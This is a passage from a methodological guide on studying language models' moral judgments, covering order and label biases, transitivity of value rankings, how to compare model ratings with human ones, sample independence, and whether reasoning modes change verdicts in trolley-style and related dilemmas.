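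pull towards the first position = (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose a model chooses to save five people in 100% of runs when that option comes first and in 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a 70% preference for saving them, and a bias towards the first option moves the rate 30 points above or below that average, depending on the order.

Averaging across the two orders corrects the estimate but hides how the model responded in each order. A model that always picks the first option averages 50% for each option, the same as a model that picks each option half the time in both orders, so researchers should report the two orders separately. It is also useful to report the percentage of dilemmas on which the model makes the same choice in both orders.

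Experimenters need to swap labels as well as positions. Two scenarios and two labels give four arrangements, since either scenario can come first and either can be "Case 1". A model that favours the first position picks the first scenario in all four, while one that favours "Case 1" picks whichever scenario has that label. An experiment that uses only the two arrangements in which "Case 1" comes first can't distinguish these biases.

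Researchers can test yes-or-no questions for order effects too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* includes a version of the trolley prompt that asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". This check takes almost no effort, but it won't reveal a bias towards the word "no" itself. Detecting that requires a pair of opposite questions. With longer lists of options, researchers should at least run the list in reverse order as well. The early OpenAI model that Park and colleagues tested almost always adopted whichever political label came last.

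### Do the choices form a ranking?

Order effects matter even more when a researcher combines many choices into a claim about what a model values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's choices can support such a claim. If a model judges disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than unfairness, it should also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. This property is called transitivity, and without it the choices form a cycle that no ranking can describe.

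The researchers made 21 pairs from short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They did this with six sets of descriptions, from the most severe wrongs to the least, and showed every pair in both orders. Five models, all without a chain of thought, chose the worse wrong in each pair by answering "1" or "2". The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling. Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across the five models.

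In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 of those did the model give every one of these choices a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, 6 of which met the 90% threshold. But when the researchers reversed the order within the pairs, the model produced a different ranking or different violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

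Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each pair, its 21 choices would form a consistent ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7! / 2²¹). But a habit of choosing the first option can also produce a consistent ranking. If the researcher always lists physical harm before unfairness, unfairness before disloyalty, and so on, a model that always answers "1" will seem to rank the wrongs in that order. Reversing the order within each pair will then reverse its ranking. Grok's near-reversal looks like a partial case of this.

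The figure of 26 out of 30 should also be read with care, because the test is strict. Seven wrongs can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a ranking counts as different even if only two closely matched wrongs trade places. A person with mild preferences might also fail the test.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, similar to how most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. An invented example with three wrongs shows how averaging can create a ranking from choices that have none.

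| Judgment | Probability in one order | In the reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In the reverse order, each comparison is reversed. On average, A is still the worst, followed by B and then C.

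The researchers call such a ranking an artifact, which is accurate if the ranking is supposed to describe how the model decides any particular case. Averaging the two orders of the same pair is the standard way to remove a position effect, and it may recover a weak preference that the effect had hidden. Averaging over the six sets is harder to defend, because they describe different acts. Human raters also judged physical harms more severe than acts of disloyalty in every set, so a model that responded only to severity would tend to give them the same places in the ranking.

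## Comparing the model's answers with human answers

After averaging a model's answers over wordings and orders, a researcher must choose how to measure their similarity to human answers, and this choice can decide the result. GPT-3.5-family models seemed to match people almost perfectly in one well-known comparison but matched them on fewer than half of the stories in another, partly because the two teams measured different things.

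### The correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared text-davinci-003's moral ratings with human averages on 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. After being given 16 other scenarios as examples, the model rated the 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. In the one dataset the paper broke down by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group.

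The team called this "just one anecdote". They suggested that models could help researchers try out hypotheses and questionnaires before a study and check results after it, but would probably never fully replace people. They also reported the model's errors. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve conflicting moral considerations, as sacrificial dilemmas do. Nie and colleagues, who found the low agreement, used dilemmas that divided people almost half the time, so the two results are compatible.

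In 2025, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues published a test of the same model and GPT-4o on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations that 940 people had rated. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate moral and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and immoral acts more harshly.

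### What each measure misses

A correlation doesn't show whether one set of ratings is higher or more spread out than the other. Suppose people rate three acts on a scale from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very right), and their average ratings are 2, 4 and 6. The table compares these averages with the ratings of three invented models.

| | Ratings | Correlation with people | Average difference | Average distance, ignoring direction |
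|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 1, 4, 7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model G | 3, 5, 7 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Model H | 3, 3, 6 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.67 |

Model F's ratings are 50% further from the middle than the human ratings, much as Grizzard's models exaggerated good and bad. Its correlation with the human ratings is perfect, and its average difference from them is zero because the errors cancel. The average distance reveals a problem but doesn't distinguish F from H, which gives the first two acts the same rating. Plotting each model's ratings against the human ratings would show what is wrong with each model.

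High correlations are also easy to get when the acts range from plainly bad to plainly good. If people rate six acts −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, a model that gives every bad act −2 and every good act 2 has a correlation of 0.93, although it may not distinguish a rude remark from a murder. Correlating the ratings separately for the bad acts and the good ones would reveal this. Grizzard's models did bunch their ratings. One used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averages over many people rarely coincide, which may explain part of the gap, but the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

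Some of the exaggeration may come from comparing a typical answer with an average. If 60% of people rate an act −4 and 40% rate it −1, the human average is −2.8. A model that always gives the most common human answer would rate the act −4, which is correct as the most common rating but too harsh as an estimate of the average.

Scoring a model by whether it agrees with the human majority suits yes-or-no questions, but a model that disagrees gets zero whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Comparing the model's percentage of "yes" answers with the human percentage for each vignette avoids this problem.

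#### The same verdict with different motives

None of these measures shows whether a model's interpretation of the act matches people's. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that were never given. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The paper compares five models' ratings of the physician's character and motives, on a scale from 1 to 6, with those of two published human samples.

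The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller sample of 125 people. With only four points, this is weak evidence of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the physician almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), the kind of failure that Model H shows. The next table shows how much the average ratings change when the physician reports the fraud instead of staying silent.

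| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility towards the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated the whistleblower as more dutiful but also more hostile, and no more eager to help others. The models' ratings described someone much closer to a simple hero. Rescaling or shifting those ratings wouldn't remove the difference, because reporting the fraud raised every model's rating of the whistleblower's wish to help but left people's ratings of it unchanged. In four of the five models, hostility was also less closely tied to the judgment of character than it was in people. That finding is less certain because the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which can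 weaken such a link.

#### Spread and effect size

Repeated answers from one model usually vary much less than answers from different people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated participants with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The simulated answers had only about 24% of the variance of the human answers, or about half the standard deviation. The "correct answer" effect that Park and colleagues found is the extreme case of this reduced variation.

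A small spread inflates Cohen's *d*, as it did when davinci-003 reached 12.11 on Greene's scenarios. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a less extreme example. In its first experiment, a partly automated car kills a pedestrian, and a news report attributes the crash to either the human driver or the automated system. On a ten-point scale, Chinese participants in an earlier study had blamed the system and its manufacturer 0.50 points more than the driver (*d* = 0.27). GPT-4, prompted in Chinese, blamed them 0.71 points more, but its *d* was 0.99. Dividing GPT-4's gap by the human standard deviation of about 1.85 gives 0.38. That makes GPT-4's bias about 1.4 times the human one, rather than the nearly four times obtained by comparing the published effect sizes. When the individual human answers are available, it is better to use the human spread for both.

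### A thousand samples from one model

Chu and colleagues treated each chat session as an independent participant. They ran 90 sessions per crash, fewer than the 162 people per crash in the earlier study, because the model's answers varied less. If there were no real difference in blame, a gap as large as the human one would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. A gap as large as GPT-4's would arise less than 0.1% of the time, despite the smaller sample.

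The extra certainty applies only to GPT-4, because all its sessions used the same weights. This is rather like asking one person 90 times and erasing their memory after each answer. At a low enough temperature, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 1,000 runs of each story would make a gap of 0.01 points significant, even though it is too small to matter.

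Survey statisticians have a formula for answers that share a source, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to this problem. The design effect is

DEFF = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of answers per source and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between sources. Dividing the total number of answers by DEFF gives the number of independent answers they are worth. A thousand people who answer once each have a DEFF of 1 and count as a thousand. If ten models answer 100 times each and *ρ* is 0.5, DEFF is 50.5, and the thousand answers are worth about 20. With a single model, the researcher can't even estimate *ρ*, because there is no other model to compare it with.

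Giving each run a different persona doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Dreher told their models to answer as people of various ages, some of them students. The two human samples differed in average age by nearly 16 years. An age difference of that size changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10.

#### Choosing the unit of analysis

Repeated runs are still useful, provided that the claim is about the thing the researcher has sampled.

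| Claim | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 blames the machine more in this story, with this prompt | Runs |
| GPT-4 blames machines more in stories of this kind | Vignettes |
| Language models blame machines more | Models |
| People blame machines more | People |

To support the claim about stories of this kind, the researcher averages the runs for each vignette, then tests those averages. Chu and colleagues wrote a new crash vignette, and people and both GPT models again judged the machine more harshly. That vignette supported their claim more than doubling the number of sessions could have.

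For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one data point, the average of its answers. *GYROval* warns that statistical tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups (here, models). Even 50 models would not be fully independent, because companies train on overlapping text and some models are modified copies of others.

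Sauter and Schirmer analysed their survey of 132 people with a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and between scenarios, so that a few harsh respondents or odd dilemmas would not be mistaken for a general effect. To compare people with language models, they pooled the human answers and treated them as a single respondent.

### Which people are the standard?

The human answers in these studies often come from Americans, and usually from people who answer surveys online. Schröder and colleagues, for example, recruited their raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid participants. Dillion and colleagues expected models to be most accurate about Western English speakers, and noted that most models fail to capture Americans over 65 and the very religious, groups whose moral views a psychologist might particularly want to know.

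*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies than for others, and were especially unreliable for the Middle East. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that the models portrayed less Western nations as less morally concerned than they are. An earlier version of the study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's models overestimated how much weight people give to care and underestimated how much they give to purity. That underestimate would matter for the dumbfounding stories, which are mostly about purity.

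These models were predicting other people's values, so their errors don't show how they would answer as assistants. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a multilingual model's own judgments with international survey data. The model's judgments on personal and bioethical questions clustered around values typical of Western countries. Translating a vignette into Persian or Chinese therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will answer as speakers of that language would.

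A second human sample helps show how close a match to expect. One of Wu and Dreher's two samples came from a university mailing list and a magazine's website, and the other from an online panel of mostly older people. The two groups read slightly different versions of the story, and their ratings of the physician's sense of duty differed by 0.34 points. The models' ratings were on average 0.70 points above people's, about twice that difference.

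### Could models stand in for participants?

The best evidence for using models as stand-ins for human participants comes from forecasting. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate participants in each condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes.

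A model can also estimate the average human answer better than one person can. In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, GPT-4 and human volunteers rated how positive or negative ambiguous words were in context. GPT-4's ratings correlated with published averages at 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the typical volunteer, and it took the averaged ratings of 11 people to do better. GPT-4 is therefore a good substitute for a small panel of word raters, but it is unlike a typical participant, whose ratings are much further from the average.

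#### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to build a stand-in for human participants. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, using the choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They converted each participant's session into text and trained the model to predict each choice from what came before it. They then tested it on participants it had not seen. When the reported scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

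Centaur also did well on several kinds of task missing from its training data, including moral decisions. In one learning task, it reproduced the mixture of strategies that different people use, so training on individual choices may help with the lack of spread in models' answers. But in most of these tests, Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices, which aren't available in a vignette study that collects one verdict per person. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mainly from learning and decision tasks and mostly from Western participants. Centaur tracked people's answers no better than plain Llama did on the behaviours reworded by Schröder and colleagues.

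Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing people's choices reveals anything about the mechanisms behind them. A researcher who wants to know how many people will refuse to push the man can use any model that predicts well, but will learn little from its predictions about whether people refuse out of emotion or on principle.

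#### The case against

Language models predict simple effects more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports their success rate as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. Many findings in moral psychology are interactions. For example, GPT-4 missed the reversal in people's judgments in the study of Billy and the motion detector.

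Researchers also choose the model, temperature, personas and wording when they build a simulated sample, and Cummins (2025) warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that these choices can change the result. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the one that looks most human has fitted the simulation to an answer they already had. That setting may do no better than the discarded ones on a new question.

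The obvious remedy is to check the simulation against people, but Schröder and colleagues point out that this has to happen for every new use. A critic they cite adds that a researcher who has collected the human data might as well use them. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, examine a middle way, in which a small human sample corrects a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

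estimate = model's average for everyone + (human average − model's average for the people who answered)

Suppose a model predicts the ratings of 1,000 people, and its predictions average 3.1. A random 100 of those people then give ratings that average 3.6, while the model's predictions for them averaged 3.0. Adding the difference of 0.6 to 3.1 corrects the model's overall bias and gives an estimate of 3.7 for all 1,000. This estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone only if the model can predict who will give high ratings and who will give low ones. If it predicts 3.0 for nearly everyone, the two model averages cancel out and the estimate is about 3.6, the average of the 100 human ratings. If the personas mattered as little as those in Wu and Dreher's study, the simulated participants would add almost nothing.

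## Testing whether reasoning changes the verdict

To test whether reasoning affects a model's verdicts, researchers compare the verdicts it gives with and without a chain of thought. Even a perfect match with human verdicts wouldn't show whether reasoning played a role. If Greene's theory applied to models, reasoning should make them more likely to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge.

### What to compare with what

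The easiest test compares a model trained to reason with one that answers at once, but two models usually also differ in size, training text and post-training, any of which could change a verdict. Turning thinking mode on and off in one model keeps the weights the same, although companies don't always allow a clean comparison. For example, Anthropic's thinking mode can't be used at a temperature of zero, and the lowest thinking setting on some Google models still allows a little reasoning.

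A researcher can also vary how much a model reasons, or have it write the same amount about something else. Each of these comparisons leaves something uncontrolled.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning model and another model | The question | Size, training text, post-training, readiness to refuse |
| One model, thinking off and on | The weights | Temperature, style of answer, pull of the answer labels |
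| One model, several reasoning settings | The weights and usually the mode | The reasoning actually written, which may not follow the setting |
| One model, moral reasoning and a non-moral task | The weights and the length limit | Moral words that the first task adds to the text |

### GPT-4o and o1-mini

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers at once, and o1-mini, which reasons first. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests about each dilemma. In the trolley prompt, they told the model that it knew the Trolley Problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

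| | Yes | No | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever: GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever: o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man: GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the man: o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Pfeffer and colleagues saw a systematic shift in ethical stance, and asked whether smarter models tend to count lives because individual rights are harder to quantify. They noted that they had tested only one company's models, on two dilemmas with one wording each.

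The results only partly fit Greene's theory. The reasoning model was more willing to push, as the theory would suggest, but the theory also predicts a smaller effect on the lever than on the push. The difference was larger for the lever (58 points) than for the push (40 points), so the gap between the two cases grew from 42 points to 59.

The researchers asked for a death count to check that the models understood the story, but this request may also have affected the answers. Since o1-mini reasons first, it could work out the count before choosing, while GPT-4o probably wrote its yes or no first. The prompt may therefore have made o1-mini especially likely to treat the question as arithmetic.

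### The same dilemmas in other words

In 2026, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which don't reason before answering. With the original prompts, the reasoning models again said "yes" more often than GPT-4o.

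He then sent 100 requests for each of four wordings: the original, one that offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one that described the case instead of naming it, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers among all replies.

| | Original | Reversed options | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever: GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
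| Pull the lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull the lever: o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull the lever: o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Push the man: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push the man: GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Push the man: o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Push the man: o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

In the lever dilemma, reasoning models and other models no longer differed once the prompt described the case or asked about permissibility. With the original wording, GPT-4o evaded or refused in 69% of its replies. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered these evasions and refusals, which hid a utilitarian verdict.

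Refusals and evasions explain most, but not all, of GPT-4o's low rate. About 17% of its replies to the original wording were "no", so leaving out the replies without a verdict would raise its rate only to about 45%. The new wordings removed the "no" answers as well. The request for advice can't be the whole cause either, because the version that described the case still asked for advice. The name "Trolley Problem" may itself have triggered a trained response.

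GPT-4o-mini's 100% is weak evidence that a model can favour pulling the lever without reasoning first, because it kept answering "yes" to the trolley question even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. Its 92% for the permissibility of pushing may reflect the same tendency to answer "yes".

The reasoning models still differed from the others on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini answered "yes" to pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, compared with 0% for the two models that don't reason first. o3 refused to answer 30% of the time, so it answered "yes" in about 61% of its other replies. But when asked whether pushing was permissible, o3 answered "yes" only 9% of the time. Because these are different models, the results can't show whether reasoning or some other part of their training made o3-mini and o3 more likely to endorse pushing.

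#### Nine days later

Himmelreich collected the first set of answers on March 5, 2026 and the second on March 14. Between those dates, GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original lever question fell from 30% to 14%, although the model version and prompt were the same. The drop is more than four times its standard error. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or something else outside the model's weights, but he had not recorded the code that identifies OpenAI's server configuration.

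If a researcher had turned thinking off for the first test date and on for the second, this drop would have looked like an effect of reasoning. It is safer to alternate between the two conditions in one session and repeat the whole comparison on another day.

### Thinking off and on

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, compared reasoning and general models on 27 scenarios from a website of absurd trolley problems. They tested 14 models with ten prompts, and in nine of these they told the model to follow a particular outlook, such as utilitarianism or family loyalty. They collected one answer for each combination of model, scenario and prompt, for a total of 3,780.

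Three of the models were tested both with and without thinking. Thinking raised the rate of pulling the lever from 59% to 66% in Alibaba's Qwen 3, and also by 7 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these figures come from the prompt that specified no moral outlook, as they seem to, 7 points is a difference of two scenarios out of 27. Changing the outlook in the prompt had a much larger effect. Averaged over models, the rate was 82% when the prompt specified utilitarianism and 31% when it specified family loyalty.

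Pulling the lever isn't always the utilitarian choice in these scenarios. In one, it saves your best friend and kills a stranger, so one person dies whatever the model does. Ding and colleagues therefore show that thinking made two models slightly more likely to intervene, but not that it made them more utilitarian.

#### Five models on 100 scenarios

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with thinking off and on. Fifteen scenarios were trolley-style cases, 25 were about moral values such as loyalty and purity, and 10 were about current controversies such as gene editing. The other 50 came from 10 stories each told in two wordings and 10 each told with three different kinds of people. The models gave a verdict, chose the ethical framework behind it from a list of six, and wrote a short justification. Because the requested format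 put the verdict first, a model with thinking off had to give its verdict before writing its reasons.

Each model answered every scenario three times with thinking on and three times with thinking off. Its verdict in each mode is the most common of the three answers. The table shows how often the verdict changed when thinking was on.

| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
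|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Most verdicts stayed the same, even in the model that wrote thousands of tokens. Claude changed only 1% of its verdicts, but this is much weaker evidence that reasoning has little effect, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain why some models changed more verdicts than others. Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts, although Gemini's "off" condition already included a little reasoning.

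With thinking off, the five models disagreed about 21 scenarios. In the footbridge scenario, for example, only Gemini accepted pushing. Of the ten possible pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios with thinking off and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose in 10 scenarios, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 7. Madur treats this result as suggestive because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons.

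Chance may also explain part of the increased agreement in the 21 scenarios. Madur chose them because the models had disagreed on them, and some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would tend to shrink in any second run, with or without thinking. In the other 79 scenarios, all five models had agreed, so agreement could not rise, and in four of them one model disagreed after thinking. Across all 100 scenarios, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1 out of 10.

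Thinking also made some verdicts less dependent on who was in the story. With it off, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent and a working-class parent for stealing food, but not a middle-class professional who chose not to pay. DeepSeek treated the three versions of a story differently in 3 of the 10 sets with thinking off and in 1 with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from 2 sets to 1. Some of these differences are justified, since being unable to pay is a better excuse than not wanting to.

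### How many flips would happen anyway?

A verdict that differs between the two modes is often called a flip, and some flips would happen even if thinking had no effect. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability *p* in both modes. If the researcher asks once in each mode, the chance of two different verdicts is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model answers "yes" with probability *p* = 0.9, two independent answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 18%. Comparing majorities of three answers instead lowers this to about 5%, because the chance that a majority is "yes" is *q* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.972, and two majorities differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). But if the model is evenly split, the majorities differ half the time however many answers the researcher collects.

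The flip rate therefore needs a baseline, which the researcher can get by running the thinking-off condition twice and counting the flips between the two runs.

Madur does not report such a baseline, but the three repeated answers give a rough idea. Depending on the model and mode, they differed on the verdict in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and on the framework in 4 to 22. By the arithmetic above, differences in 7 scenarios would produce at most about 5 flips by chance, and differences in 22 up to about 15. Noise may therefore account for some of the verdict flips (6% to 9%) and much of the change in named frameworks.

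Frameworks changed more often than verdicts in all five models, but they also varied more when conditions stayed the same. This weakens Madur's conclusion that thinking relabels the reasons for a verdict more often than it changes the verdict. A separate baseline for each model would show how much of the difference is due to thinking.

#### Flips in both directions

Madur also doesn't report which way the verdicts flipped. DeepSeek's eight flips could consist of four towards the utilitarian verdict and four away from it, in which case it would be exactly as utilitarian as before. The net shift measures this:

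net shift = (flips towards − flips away) / number of scenarios

The results below are invented, with 100 scenarios in each row.

| | Flips | Towards the utilitarian verdict | Away from it | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, run twice | 5 | 3 | 2 | +1 point |
| Model J, thinking off and on | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 points |
| Model K, thinking off and on | 8 | 8 | 0 | +8 points |

Both models have a flip rate of 8%, only slightly above the baseline of 5%. Model J shows no net shift, and its three extra flips could easily be chance. Model K's eight flips all went the same way, which would happen less than 1% of the time if flips were equally likely in each direction. Seven out of eight would be less convincing, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

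Thinking can have an effect even when the net shift is zero. If Model J's four flips towards the utilitarian verdict were all in stories like the switch case and its four flips away from it were all in stories like the footbridge, thinking would have widened the gap between the two kinds of story. The researcher should therefore count the flips in each direction separately for each kind.

Counting flips also discards information. If a model's rate of "yes" answers falls from 95% to 55%, its majority verdict stays the same, but a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a flip. At a temperature of zero, which Madur used for three of the five models, the smaller change could reverse every answer. With enough answers per scenario, it is better to compare the percentages directly.

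### A changed answer without a changed view

Thinking can also change how a model responds to the form of a question. Huang compared Claude Opus 5 with thinking off and at maximum reasoning. The model's position on the dilemmas, as estimated from its ratings, differed by only about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. But with thinking off, its choices also depended on the words "yes" and "no" and on the order and labels of the options. These effects were all small at maximum reasoning.

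On a single yes-or-no question, Opus 5 could therefore change its verdict even though its view of the dilemma had hardly changed. Reasoning doesn't always remove such effects. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed at every reasoning setting. Tests with and without reasoning both need the full set of opposite questions and rearranged options, because researchers can't assume that the bias in one cancels the bias in the other.

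The effect of reasoning also depends on what the model is asked to judge. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) used stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have caused the illness. They tested seven models with thinking off and on. In five, thinking raised the ratings of how responsible that patient was, and in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash the average rise was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale. This generally brought the models' ratings closer to people's.

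Reasoning hardly changed the decision about the kidney. About two-thirds of human participants gave it to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random, with or without reasoning. Random allocation was already so common that reasoning could hardly have increased it, but reasoning could have moved the models towards the human answer and did not. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable commitment to equal treatment. The models also rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair, which supports that interpretation, but post-training against discrimination could explain both the ratings and the choices.

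### Does more reasoning have more effect?

Researchers can test whether longer reasoning changes verdicts more by raising the model's thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens it may spend on reasoning. They also have to report how many tokens the model actually wrote, because a larger budget may not lead to more reasoning. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), which did not test moral judgment, found that Opus 5 wrote a median of 18,600 reasoning tokens for its first program with a budget of 4,000 per request, and 17,800 with a budget of 32,000. The model made many requests for each program and rarely came near either limit.

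*HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether models acting as agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. When the models had a moral instruction, turning reasoning off raised the share of animals killed from 4.5% to 94.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% in GPT-5 mini. Adding more reasoning had a much smaller effect. Haiku killed 8.3% of the animals with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 2.7% with 8,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 killed 0.6% at all three effort settings.

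The large effect of turning reasoning off may come from failures in carrying out the task rather than a change in moral judgment. An agent has to remember the instruction, notice the animal and plan a way round it, and a model that can't reason first may fail at any of these. Asking the model separately whether killing the animal would be wrong would help distinguish these failures from a different verdict.

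#### The girl and the camera

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for models from mid-2026. The researchers wrote 285 short prompts in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater and a camera is lying in the same water. A robot has to choose which to move first, and the other must wait 30 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes chose the girl, on the grounds that human safety comes before equipment. Four human raters always chose the object, though the researchers had selected scenes in which reviewers agreed that the object was at greater risk.

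The next table shows how often the models put the person or animal first. They answered each prompt four times at each setting.

| Model | Lowest reasoning setting | Next setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
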